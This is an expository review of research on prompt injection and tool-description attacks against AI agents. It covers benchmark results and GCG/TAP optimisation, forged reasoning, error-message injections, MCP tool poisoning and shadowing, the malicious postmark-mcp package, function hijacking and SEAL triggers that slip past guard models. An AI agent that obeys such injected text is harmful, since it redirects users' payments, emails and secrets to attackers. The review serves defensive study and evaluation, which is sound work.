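Zhan and colleagues also ran into a difficulty that chat attackers don't have. GPT-4 helped them draft the attacker instructions, and about 30% of the drafts lacked a value that the function required. An instruction to sell some bitcoin, for instance, didn't name the currency to sell it for. The agent would have had to ask for the missing values, so the researchers added them by hand. A real attacker would have to know or guess what each function needs.

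InjecAgent tests one reaction to one result, while *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has agents complete whole tasks in four simulated workplaces: an office with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each workplace has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same workplace gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases. The workplaces have 74 functions in total, and some tasks need up to 18 calls. The attacker's text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in an email or on a web page.

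Fixed code compares the state of the simulated workplace before and after each run to determine whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. The researchers did not use a language model as judge because a successful injection might take over the judge too.

The main attack posed as an important message from the user, addressed the model by name and asked it to do the attacker's task first. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. Leaving out the user's and model's names made little difference (45.8%), but getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. Injected text worked best near the end of a function result, with average success of up to 70%. The rate was 92% in the Slack tasks, where attackers controlled much of what the functions returned. One of the attacker's travel tasks never succeeded because it required the agent to both book an expensive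 hotel and email out personal details, and the agent often did only one.

More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is because a weak model may follow the injected instructions but fail to complete the attacker's task. A low attack success rate in this kind of test can therefore reflect limited ability as well as resistance to injection.

### Newer models on the same kind of test

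Two studies from 2026 give a better idea of more recent models, though their results look very different at first sight.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models on AgentDojo's four workplaces by adding fixed attack text to the result of a function that the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded 37.5% of the time on average, with rates of 54.9% for GPT-4.1 and 8.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. When they moved the same text into the function's description, many models changed rank, so a low rate for attacks through function results doesn't show that a model resists injection in general.

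Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered function calling, coding and computer use. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

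The 37.5% and 3% figures come from different tests of different models, so the gap between them doesn't mean that models became safer or that amateurs are bad at these attacks. The competition counted every attempt, including early and careless ones, and apparently also required attackers to keep the user from noticing. The attacker in the AgentDojo study controlled a function, an advantage that an outsider who sends an email doesn't have.

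An attacker who can easily send many emails doesn't need a high success rate. As a rough estimate, if attempts were independent, a rate of 0.5% per attempt would give the attacker an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's higher rate, it would take about eight.

### Can a program find the injection?

GCG and TAP automated jailbreaking in chat. GCG optimises tokens using access to the model's weights, while TAP has one language model write attacks on another. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr adapted both methods to function results in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). They paired five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's workplaces, for 80 pairs in total, and targeted GPT-5 and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B.

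Let f be everything in the context that the attacker can't change, including the system prompt, the user's request and the schemas. Let x be the attacker's text, C(f, x) the context with that text in place (in the body of an email, say), and y the output the attacker wants. The attack looks for

x* = argmaxₓ P(y | C(f, x))

which is the text that makes the desired output most probable. A universal attack looks for one text that works in many situations, so it maximises the sum of these probabilities over a set of training tasks.

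Hofer and colleagues got better results from GCG when the target y was a sentence in which the agent announces that it will carry out the attacker's task, rather than the function call itself. Calls are long strings of punctuation and names that fail if one character is wrong. The agreeable opening used in chat jailbreaks therefore worked here too, and the call followed from the announcement. They kept the attacker's instruction fixed and let GCG choose 15 tokens before it and 15 after. On the office tasks, this arrangement succeeded about 14% of the time, compared with 8% when all 30 tokens came first and 3% when they all came last, as in an ordinary adversarial suffix.

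| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, written for one task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| GCG, optimised for one task | 23.0% | Below 1% |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | Below 1% |

The GCG figures for GPT-5 come from text optimised on the open models. Hofer and colleagues couldn't run TAP on Gemma3-4B because they lacked software that served the model with function calling. Gemma resisted GCG better than Qwen did, but it was also worse at the ordinary tasks, so its resistance may come partly from being less capable, an effect that AgentDojo describes.

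The 4.7% for GPT-5 is an average over all attempts. With four independent attempts per pair, the universal attack succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs, or 24 of the 80. The attack written for a single task had almost the same average but succeeded at least once on only about 14% of pairs, so it worked more reliably on those.

The study gives several reasons why chat methods were less effective here. Published jailbreaks often succeed more than 80% of the time, but a jailbreak only has to produce a certain kind of text, while these attacks had to produce particular calls with precise arguments. GCG also gained nothing from its gradients. When the researchers replaced its shortlist of promising tokens with random ones, success on two of the workplaces was about 33%, compared with 25% for the original method. They conclude that the landscape GCG searches is too rugged for gradients to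 guide it usefully, at least with a reasonable amount of computing time.

GCG's injections also transferred poorly to other models. When the researchers took injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them elsewhere, they succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for the universal version. In 2023, by contrast, Zou's team had found suffixes on small open models that also worked on the main commercial chatbots. The competition provides independent evidence that attacks are now harder to transfer to closed models, since Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.

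TAP did better because it works with meaning. Its success depended heavily on the model that wrote the attacks. When GPT-5-mini wrote them instead of GPT-5, the universal attack's success rate on Qwen fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. The writing model's safety training sometimes interfered, and in a few cases the model produced an injection that openly warned the target not to trust the injection. The judge that guided the search was also poor. On Qwen, nearly half of the successes it predicted were failures. These errors would have misdirected the search, but they don't affect the rates in the table, which come from AgentDojo's fixed checks.

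TAP could hijack Qwen with text that imitated an urgent order from an administrator, but GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders and continued with the user's task. The injections that worked on GPT-5 fitted that task. When the user wanted the agent to deal with a bill, the injected text looked like the bill's payment details. When the user wanted a calendar entry, it looked like a technical notice that the calendar would stay locked until the agent deleted a certain file. GPT-5 noticed that the account number on the bill had an odd format and asked for confirmation, but still included the false details in its plan. In other cases, GPT-5 asked questions and the attack failed because nobody was there to answer on the attacker's behalf.

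### Judging a source by its style

A weaker model follows an order from a fake administrator even though the context labels the order as a function result. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) attributes this to role confusion, the tendency to judge the source of a text more by its style than by its label.

The experiment in which rewording cut average attack success from 61% to 10% used an attack called CoT Forgery. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the context marks that reasoning as a separate role, which the model is supposed to trust. The attacker adds a passage that imitates the style of this reasoning and concludes that a harmful request is acceptable. Absurd arguments, such as ones that justified the request by the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

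The rewording test appears to come from chat, but a second experiment gives direct evidence about function results. An agent with access to a command line and a file of secrets had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command, written in the user's voice, to upload the file. The command alone worked 0% to 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. With forged reasoning added, it worked 56% to 70% of the time.

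To find out how models represent the source of a text internally, Ye and colleagues built what they call role probes.

1. They took ordinary web text and placed the same passages inside the markers for each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, answer and function result.
2. They recorded the vector h that the model computes for each token.
3. They trained a simple classifier to predict the role from the vector. Because the passages were identical, only the effect of the markers could help it.
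4. They applied the classifier to new text. The "userness" of a token is P(user | h), the probability that the classifier assigns to the user role.

They then put user messages from 200 real conversations inside function-result markers. On four open models, userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of the function-result role never exceeded 20%. If the markers had determined the role, userness should have dropped to about zero.

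In the last experiment, the researchers hid one fixed command in web pages using 212 framings, some of which simply stated that the next text came from the user. They measured userness on the command's text only, excluding the text of the framing. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the lowest-userness group and 70% of the time in the highest. AgentDojo's most effective attack had also claimed to come from the user, and its success rate halved when it used the wrong name.

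This is good evidence that role confusion matters, but a framing that raises userness could also make the command more persuasive in some other way. Ye and colleagues partly address this by showing that userness still predicts success among framings that declare the same role. The probes need access to a model's internals, and the four models Ye and colleagues examined have 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the measurements may not hold for the largest commercial models.

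Ye and colleagues go further and claim that current models resist injection only by memorising what known attacks look like. This would explain why a plain command to upload secrets often fails but succeeds when something unfamiliar is added to it, as well as Claude 2's odd result on InjecAgent. The experiments are consistent with the claim, but they don't examine what the models learned in training.

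### The same words in three places

Style can't be the whole explanation, because identical text can succeed or fail depending on when the agent reads it. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents, which write and run software. The attacker controls one component of a shared project, such as a server that the agent's program has to contact. The researchers delivered exactly the same malicious text in three ways and made sure the model read it each time.

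| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log of the running program | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message in response to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The percentages would fit as few as 45 trials in each cell, but differences this large are very unlikely to be chance.

Error messages often say what went wrong and how to fix it, and an agent that ignored this advice would be bad at its job. Injected text doesn't have to sound like the user if it arrives when the agent is looking for such instructions. The injections that worked on GPT-5 similarly presented the attacker's action as a step in the user's task. This looks like competing objectives, one of the causes Wei and colleagues proposed for jailbreaks, with the model's drive to finish the task helping the attacker. The error format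 may also change which role the model assigns to the text, and role probes could test that.

### False data without a command

Some attacks contain nothing that a model could mistake for an instruction. *SPA (2026)*, which proposes a defence for agents, distinguishes attacks that change an agent's plan from attacks that change only the data the plan uses. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice on which an attacker has altered the account number, the agent reads the invoice, calls the payment function and confirms the payment as planned, but the money goes to the attacker. The message that gives a false new address for Dana works in the same way.

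These attacks don't depend on role confusion. A model could classify the invoice as outside data, follow no instructions in it, and still pay the wrong account, because the user asked it to use the invoice's details for the payment. People fall for forged invoices too. Preventing this requires another defence, such as checking the account number against a trusted record.

Attackers can also lie about where data comes from. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents (2026)* describes attacks on three coding agents that read discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. An agent might have instructions to trust only a project's maintainers, the people responsible for it. The attacker forges a comment's author information so that a malicious command looks like a fix from a maintainer. The attacker still supplies a command, but the agent accepts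 it because of the false label. Séparating user text from function results more clearly wouldn't help much, because a real maintainer's comment would also arrive in a function result.

All three agents asked the user for approval before they ran a command. But their explanations repeated the false claim that a maintainer had suggested the command, which gave the user a reason to agree. An approval step depends on accurate information, and here the attacker had corrupted that information.

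False claims can also lead a model to put private data into an argument, as the misleading memo did in the experiment by Dong and colleagues. The 60 sessions with a leak exposed 195 protected values, an average of 3.25 out of the four in each profile (age, gender, income bracket and occupation). The model had permission to read all four. Ordinary access controls determine which functions an agent may call and which records it may open, but not which details from those records it may put into a particular argument.

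### From test models to products

A simulated bank is easier to attack than a commercial product with its own safeguards, so Fu and colleagues repeated their tests on two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In their own test setup, ten attacks on five models had succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). The success rate was 61.3% on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code.

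The products blocked several attacks that openly named a sensitive command, file or permission. Many of these worked again when the researchers rewrote them as general diagnostic advice and left the agent to work out the command. The products seem to have learned to react to certain words, a weakness that Ye and colleagues attribute to memorised defences.

Researchers ran these tests, and the demonstration with forged maintainer comments, in environments they had built. The same is true of a 2025 case that Ye and colleagues cite, in which Nassi and colleagues used an emailed invitation to locate a person, extract data and switch on a boiler. The earlier attacks on Bing Chat and Slack AI also came from researchers and a security company. Together, these cases show that injected text can control functions in real products, but they can't show how often criminals have tried it.

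An attacker who controls a live component can adapt each response to what the agent does, instead of relying on one planted message. Fu and colleagues used this to keep agents in a loop of repeated debugging, which consumed more than 2,000 times as many tokens as the normal task. In another experiment, a compromised agent wrote the malicious text into a project file, and a new agent later read the file and came under its influence.

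## What can an attacker do by writing a function's description?

The program that runs a function doesn't use its description, so rewriting the description doesn't change how the function works. But the model reads the description of every available function before it writes any call, and apart from names and parameters it has little else to choose by. Belkhiter, Zizzo and colleagues (2026) give this reason for attacking descriptions in *Breaking MCP with Function Hijacking Attacks*. Changing a function's name or parameters may break software that depends on them, while changing its description affects only the model.

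A description also reaches the model more reliably than a malicious email. The email can affect the model only if the assistant reads it, but the description is normally in the context for every request, even requests unrelated to the function.

In tool poisoning, an attacker writes a description that steers what the model does next, often with other people's functions. In preference manipulation and function hijacking, the description steers which function the model selects. These attacks can overlap, because a hidden instruction can name the function to call.

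### Instructions that the user doesn't see

Invariant Labs, which develops security software for AI agents, introduced the term "tool poisoning" in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two experiments with Cursor, a coding assistant that can connect to MCP servers.

In the first, a malicious server offered a function for adding two numbers. The function also had a text parameter, which addition doesn't need. According to the description, the function would fail unless the model first read two private files and copied their contents into that parameter. One file typically holds passwords for other servers, and the other was a private login key. The description also included an instruction to distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor read the files and sent their contents to the malicious server as an ordinary argument.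 The user had to approve the call, but the approval window didn't show the whole argument, so the user couldn't see the key.

The second experiment added a trusted server with a function for sending email. The malicious server again offered only addition, but the attacker claimed in the function's description that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address. Cursor then sent the user's emails to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient. Cursor didn't need to call the addition function for the attack to work, and the user sees only a call to the trusted email function. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing.

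Willison calls such cases "confused deputy" attacks, an older computer security term for tricking a program into using its legitimate access on someone else's behalf. The malicious server in the second experiment had no access to the user's email, but the assistant did.

Invariant Labs, which sells protection against this problem, ran these demonstrations on one product and reported no success rates. It says the attack would work on any application that fails to check or display descriptions properly. That seems too confident, since the model might refuse, but the experiments show that a description can affect calls to functions written by someone else. A co-author of the notice, Luca Beurer-Kellner, wrote separately as lbeurerkellner (2025) that descriptions deserve the same scrutiny as user input and untrusted code.

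An MCP server can change a description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull, so checking the description once isn't enough. Invariant Labs recommends that applications show users the full description and lock each server to one version. Applications can lock the version with a checksum, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if the text does. A checksum would reveal a later change, but not a description that was malicious from the start.

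### A malicious server that didn't need the model

A real case of a server turning malicious became public in September 2025. Postmark, an email delivery service, has an official MCP server on GitHub that lets assistants send email. Someone copied its code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public collection of software packages. Koi Security, which discovered the theft, found that the first 15 versions worked normally, but the next had one extra line of code that sent the publisher a hidden copy of every email.

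The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September and reports that the developer later deleted the package. It was described at the time as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, it had 1,500 downloads a week, though downloads don't measure how many people sent email through it.

This was a rug pull but not tool poisoning, because the server's code would copy the message even if the model selected the right function and wrote the right recipient. A checksum of the description would not have helped, but pinning the package's version would have kept existing users on a clean one. The case shows that people publish malicious MCP servers, but it isn't evidence that criminals have used descriptions to control a model.

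### Poisoned descriptions and eight defences

*Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2026) measured how often instructions in function descriptions work on four small open models. It used 172 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model can choose the right function from a short list and fill in its arguments. The attacker always aimed to make the model call one extra function, whose code tries to delete a database table.

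Dolcetti and colleagues tried three attacks. Direct prompt injection put the malicious function and a fake order from an administrator in the user's message. Simple tool poisoning added a similar order to the description of every function on the list. Renaming tool poisoning added text to the descriptions that drew attention to a variable in the functions' code, and put a further order inside that variable. This last attack is possible only if the model can see the code, which it normally can't, but the researchers included it because a company might show a model the code of its own functions.

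| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Granite-3.2-8B | Granite-3.3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calls without an attack | 92% | 66% | 84% | 78% |
| ASR, direct prompt injection | 94% | 58% | 56% | 0% |
| ASR, simple tool poisoning | 95% | 23% | 12% | 51% |
| ASR, renaming tool poisoning | 74% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Granite-3.3 always ignored the order when it was in the user's message but followed it about half the time when it was in the descriptions. Llama and Granite-3.2 were more vulnerable when the order was in the message. Testing injections only in user messages would therefore have given a misleading ranking of how well these models resist injections in descriptions. Sakib's team found a similar problem when it moved injections from function results to descriptions.

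The attacker in the two poisoning tests is unusually powerful, because the malicious instruction appears in every description on the list. Someone who writes one MCP server among several could normally control only that server's descriptions. But the instructions were crude and obvious, and a more careful attacker might do better.

Dolcetti and colleagues then tested eight defences. The table gives their results against simple tool poisoning.

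| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| A code model rewrites each description from the function's code | ASR falls to 0% on all four models | Llama makes 11 points fewer correct calls, the others at most 2 |
| Approved functions get a secret code in their names | The program catches every call to the malicious function | Rejects 50% of Llama's calls, 1% to 3% of the others' |
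| Software disguises function names and code | ASR from 19% to 94% | Llama makes 18 points fewer correct calls |
| A text-similarity model picks the function | ASR from 13% to 99% | 4 to 21 points fewer correct calls |
| A guard model inspects descriptions and code | Flags every attack | 22% false alarms |
| A guard model compares the call with the request | Catches 5% to 19% of successful attacks | 11% to 13% false alarms |
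| A guard model compares the functions with the request | Catches 44% to 54% of successful attacks | 47% false alarms |
| A guard model inspects the user's message | Catches nothing | No false alarms |

Rewriting the descriptions works well because the attacker's words never reach the model that chooses the function. But it requires access to the code, which the user of a remote MCP server usually can't see. It also doesn't protect against the command in the user's message, which still succeeded 94% of the time on Qwen. The guard that inspects the message caught every direct injection but no poisoned description.

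Even with the secret code, the model still tries to call the malicious function, but the program refuses to run it because the name lacks the code. This works only if someone has already decided which functions to approve. A user who had approved postmark-mcp would have given it a valid code. Choosing functions by text similarity could raise the attack's success rate, from 51% to 99% on Granite-3.3.

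### Advertising to a model

An attacker can influence the model's choice without giving it an order. Several MCP servers may offer the same service, such as web search, and some charge for each use. In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a seller who wants the model to choose their server over its competitors, and call this kind of attack preference manipulation.

Their simplest method starts the function's name or description with a claim that it is the best. Across eight kinds of server and five models, this worked 100% of the time in most settings. Each test used only ten requests per kind of server, but the model had several near-identical functions to choose from. Belkhiter's team, which later repeated the experiment, says there were six, so a random choice would have succeeded about 17% of the time.

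A user who looks at the description will notice the boast, so Wang and colleagues also tried something closer to ordinary advertising.

1. GPT-4o rewrites the description in one of four styles: expert endorsement, emotional appeal, exaggeration or subliminal suggestion.
2. GPT-4o produces variations and combines pairs of descriptions, each time trying to make the result look less suspicious.
3. GPT-4o keeps the least suspicious candidates and repeats the second step. After a set number of rounds, it picks a winner.

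The search never checks whether a description attracts more calls, so any influence on the model has to come from the advertising style and survive the editing. Wang and colleagues still report that these descriptions remained highly effective and were harder for people and other models to spot. They estimate that preference manipulation could unfairly shift more than $200,000 a year among web-search servers alone, though this depends on their assumptions about a young market.

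*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists related tricks. A seller can pack a description with search terms, call the function "recommended" or "fastest", or write text that closely matches common requests. Matching common requests can help the function get shortlisted when an application has too many functions to show the model and first narrows them down by comparing their descriptions with the request.

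Marketing is hard to distinguish from an attack, because an honest seller may also call a search service reliable and precise. If the chosen server does what the user asked at a fair price, the main victims are its competitors. But an attacker could use the same methods to have private data sent to their own server, and a description written for either purpose might look the same.

### Optimising a description to hijack the call

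Preference manipulation works when the functions are nearly interchangeable. An attacker who uses function hijacking tries to make the model select a function that doesn't suit the request. In one demonstration by Belkhiter and colleagues, the user asked for a list of Slack channels and the model called a function that posts a message.

The attacker in their study controls the description of one function and can't see the user's request. They add a string of tokens to the description and optimise it with GCG, the method Zou's team used to find adversarial suffixes for jailbreaks. The difference is in the text they want the model to produce. Let q be the request, F(s) the list of functions with the suffix s in the attacker's description, and n₁, …, nₘ the tokens that begin a call and give the name of the attacker's function. The loss is

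L(s) = −log P(n₁, …, nₘ | F(s), q)

This loss is the same as the jailbreak attack's, except that the target is a function name instead of an agreeable opening. The search works the same way.

The target ends at the function's name, and Belkhiter and colleagues rely on the model to fill in the arguments. This shortens the target, but the attacker chooses only the function, not its arguments. In the Slack demonstration, the model posted the words "List available channels" to what looks like a made-up channel. In another demonstration, the user wanted to create a code repository called Hello World. The model instead called a function for deleting repositories, which the researchers had added to the server for the demonstration, but gave it a different repository's name.

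Reasoning models needed a different target. Qwen3 models normally write out their reasoning before they call a function, which puts the function's name later in the output and gives the model a chance to work out which function is right. Belkhiter and colleagues therefore started the target with an empty reasoning section, followed by the call. Qwen3 already uses this format when a developer switches reasoning off. The suffix now has to make the model skip its reasoning as well as choose the wrong function, which made the attack harder on the two larger Qwen3 models.

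### Results on single requests

Belkhiter and colleagues tested five open models, ranging from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on 200 items from the Berkeley test. Each item had one request and two to four functions. They put the right function first and attacked the second, using suffixes 60 tokens long.

They counted the calls that named the attacker's function and, separately, those that were also valid, with the right number and types of arguments. For comparison, they had Llama-3-70B read each request and write a new function that seemed to fit it perfectly. They added this function to the list without optimising it, an attack they call function injection. The table gives the results with reasoning switched off.

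| | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function without an attack | 88% | 96% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Hijacking, function named | 97% | 99% | 100% | 70% | 82% |
| Hijacking, valid call | 88% | 92% | 92% | 65% | 73% |
| Injected function, named | 80% | 79% | 91% | 86% | 91% |
| Injected function, valid call | 59% | 56% | 58% | 55% | 57% |
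| Preference manipulation (simple boast), function named | 1% | 10% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

Hijacking succeeded 70% to 100% of the time. Its rates were the same with reasoning switched on, because the suffix makes the model skip reasoning. The injected function succeeded slightly less often with reasoning on, and its rates ranged from 79% to 91% across both settings.

Qwen3-8B chose the plainly worded function more often than the hijacked one in both settings, as did Qwen3-14B with reasoning off. But fewer of the calls to injected functions were valid, so hijacking does better on every model if only valid calls count. Even valid calls may be useless to an attacker, because the validity check doesn't test whether the arguments make sense, as the Slack example shows.

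The two attacks also differ in how obvious the model's mistake is. A hijacked model has selected a function that is plainly wrong for the task. Choosing an injected function isn't an obvious mistake, because the description fits the request. The danger is that the function's code may do something else, as with postmark-mcp.

Preference manipulation almost never worked in this test, because calling an unrelated function the best doesn't make it look useful. When Belkhiter and colleagues repeated the original experiment with near-identical functions, the manipulation worked as Wang's team had reported.

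The suffix made up about 5% of the input on average, compared with 25% to 50% in the original GCG attacks, because the list of functions is much longer than a typical chat request. On Llama-3.2-3B, a 60-token suffix hijacked almost every request, while a 10-token suffix hijacked 65%. Finding a suffix took longer when there were more functions or when the attacked function came later in the list.

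### One suffix for many requests

An attacker who publishes a function doesn't know what its users will ask for. A suffix that works for only one request would be of little use, so Belkhiter and colleagues also optimised one suffix over several requests by adding up the losses:

L(s) = Σⱼ −log P(n₁, …, nₘ | F(s), qⱼ)

Suppose that with the current suffix, the model calls the attacker's function with probability 0.9 for one request and 0.01 for another. The total loss is 0.11 + 4.61 = 4.71, after rounding. Swap A raises the first probability to 0.99 and leaves the second unchanged, for a total of 4.62. Swap B lowers the first to 0.6 but raises the second to 0.2, for a total of 0.51 + 1.61 = 2.12, so the search keeps swap B. Because of the logarithm, a very small probability adds a large loss, so a suffix that works fairly well on every request has a lower total than one that works perfectly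 on some and never on others.

In the main test, Belkhiter and colleagues trained each suffix on ten requests that needed the same function with different arguments, such as questions about different cities. They then tried it on new requests that reworded the original one.

| | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, training requests | 100% | 95.5% | 66.7% |
| Hijacking, new requests | 81.9% | 72.7% | 62.5% |
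| Injected function, new requests, reasoning off | 86.2% | 82.5% | 79.3% |
| Injected function, new requests, reasoning on | Not applicable | 67.7% | 72.8% |

The injected function did better than hijacking on the new requests in all but one case. This comparison probably favours the injected function, because the new requests mean exactly the same as the one it was written for. On the requests with different arguments, it succeeded only 31% to 52% of the time, well below hijacking.

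The "new requests" were also an easier test than the term suggests, because they only reworded a familiar task. Suffixes trained on one kind of task failed when a request called for a different function. Belkhiter and colleagues overcame this limit by training suffixes on a mixture of tasks. An attacker could therefore choose between a suffix that takes over many kinds of request and one that acts only on a particular kind. The second would be harder for users to notice.

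A real list of functions may also change after the attack begins. In a test on a single item, an ordinary suffix worked with up to about three extra functions but became unreliable with five or more. A suffix trained on lists of different lengths still worked more than 85% of the time with 25 extra functions. This is very thin evidence, but it suggests that attackers can prepare for such changes.

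### How practical is hijacking?

GCG requires access to the model's weights, and someone who writes an MCP server usually doesn't know which model its users have. When Belkhiter and colleagues moved suffixes from one open model to another, the success rate fell to between 11.2% and 27.6%. Suffixes from Qwen3 models did worst on Mistral, possibly because they were partly optimised to make the model skip a reasoning section, which Mistral doesn't have. The researchers didn't test any closed models. Hofer's team found that GCG text for function results rarely worked on the main commercial models, so I expect low rates there for descriptions too, but only a test could confirm this.

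The attack also takes a lot of computation. On Qwen3-8B, producing one suffix for many requests took about 54 hours on two powerful graphics processors. For comparison, Belkhiter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini revise an injected function over ten rounds, which cost less than a cent. This method did worse than hijacking on the training requests for all three models, but it beat hijacking on new requests for both Qwen models when reasoning was on.

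The rates above also come from tests in which the model always picked its most probable next token. When it chose with some randomness, as it does in most applications, success on the training requests fell from 66.7% to 52.5% on Qwen3-8B and by about 6 points on the other two models.

The hijacking suffix is conspicuous in a function's description because it puts 60 tokens of gibberish in what should be a short, readable sentence. Belkhiter and colleagues call hijacking less noticeable than earlier attacks, which may be true for someone who sees only the model's answer. They tested a filter that removes suspicious-looking strings from descriptions. It cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 28% on Mistral and to 7% or less on the Qwen models, but it also removed useful text, and correct calls fell by 3 to 9 points when there was no attack. Cutting descriptions down to near their original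 length worked even better, but a defender who receives a poisoned description doesn't know its original length.

### Poisoning a long task

In the hijacking tests, the attack had to influence only one call. But agents often work for many rounds, and the attacker may want the model to wait for a certain event. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *SEAL* whether a poisoned description still works late in a task.

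In one experiment, researchers disguised a malicious function as a translation service. Its description told the model to use it whenever retrieved text was corrupted. In a 20-round task, they inserted corrupted text at one point and checked whether the model called the function in the next round. They repeated this 20 times for every possible position.

They call an attack ε-persistent if, in every round t where the trigger is present,

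P(the model calls the malicious function in round t) ≥ ε

The worst round therefore determines the score, so an attack that always works in round 3 but never in round 15 has a persistence of zero. The plain description scored close to zero on most models. Qwen-2.5-72B followed it in some early rounds and almost never after that, while Qwen-2.5-7B ignored it from the start.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models weren't connecting the corrupted text with the instruction they had read earlier. To test this, they started the model's reasoning with a phrase that mentioned the corrupted text. Persistence on Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 0 to about 0.9, which shows that the smaller model could follow the description at any point if something pointed it to the corruption. The result doesn't show that a long context caused the failure, since that model had failed in early rounds too.

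SEAL tries to make the model write such a phrase by itself. Like GCG, it optimises a string of tokens (the trigger) to make chosen words more probable. It also penalises strings that are too improbable as text. It first finds a separate trigger for each of many stages in simulated tasks. Then it combines them into one, going through the trigger's positions in turn and keeping a replacement only if it improves the average result over all the stages.

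In one version of the attack, the trigger is the corrupted text, so the attacker has to publish the function and also plant the text in something the agent will retrieve. In the other, the attacker describes the malicious function as a way to resolve contradictions and includes the trigger in that description. The attack then takes effect when the agent comes across conflicting information.

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions in seven realistic scenarios. They report a percentage for each, but some are based on only five runs, so the total across all scenarios is more informative.

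| Successful attacks out of 52 | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain poisoned description | 4 (8%) | 38 (73%) |
| SEAL, trigger in retrieved text | 39 (75%) | 47 (90%) |
| SEAL, trigger in the description | 41 (79%) | 40 (77%) |

SEAL succeeded far more often than the plain description on Qwen. On Llama, the plain description already succeeded in nearly three-quarters of the runs, and the version of SEAL with its trigger in the description did hardly any better. Whether ordinary tool poisoning fades over a long task therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

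The triggers were optimised on these two small models, but Zhou and colleagues report that triggers in retrieved text also worked on larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Hijacking suffixes transferred much less well between models. One possible reason is that SEAL's description says in plain language when to use the function, which any capable model can understand, so the optimised string only has to draw attention to the problem.

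The plain language also helps SEAL avoid detection. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o check descriptions for hidden instructions. It caught all five of the older, more obvious injection attacks and had no false positives. But it missed every SEAL description and every description written in the advertising style of Wang's team. In a second test, GPT-5 checked the agent's reasoning for unjustified changes of plan. It missed at least two-thirds of the retrieved-text attacks in every scenario, and in one scenario it also blocked half of the harmless runs.

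The description contains nothing that the first check clearly should have flagged. Repairing corrupted text is a reasonable service, and an honest author would describe it in much the same words. Whether the function is malicious depends on what its code does with the text it receives, and neither the model nor an inspector can learn that from the description.

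## Where do prompt attacks and function-calling attacks overlap, and where do they differ?

SEAL puts a plain-language instruction and a computer-optimised string into a function description. Researchers had already used both against chat models. But the attacker's aim, to make the model call a certain function in the middle of someone else's task, has no obvious equivalent in chat. There is therefore evidence for describing SEAL either as an old attack in a new position or as one that only function calling made possible.

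### Old attacks in a new position

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "instruction boundary collapse" for a model's failure to separate instructions from data in its single sequence of tokens. The survey describes this failure as the main mechanism behind both jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection, and as a factor that worsens function-calling failures.

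*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) classes tool poisoning as a form of indirect prompt injection. Dolcetti and colleagues designed both their direct injections and their poisoned descriptions to trigger a call to the same malicious function.

Jailbreak wording also carries over to other attacks. Chat jailbreaks ask the model to open with agreement, and Wu and colleagues put the same request in a parameter's description. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, excludes collections of harmful requests that have no developer or user instructions to override. But it includes personas, refusal suppression and meaningless strings of tokens, which came from jailbreak research, because they recur in injections.

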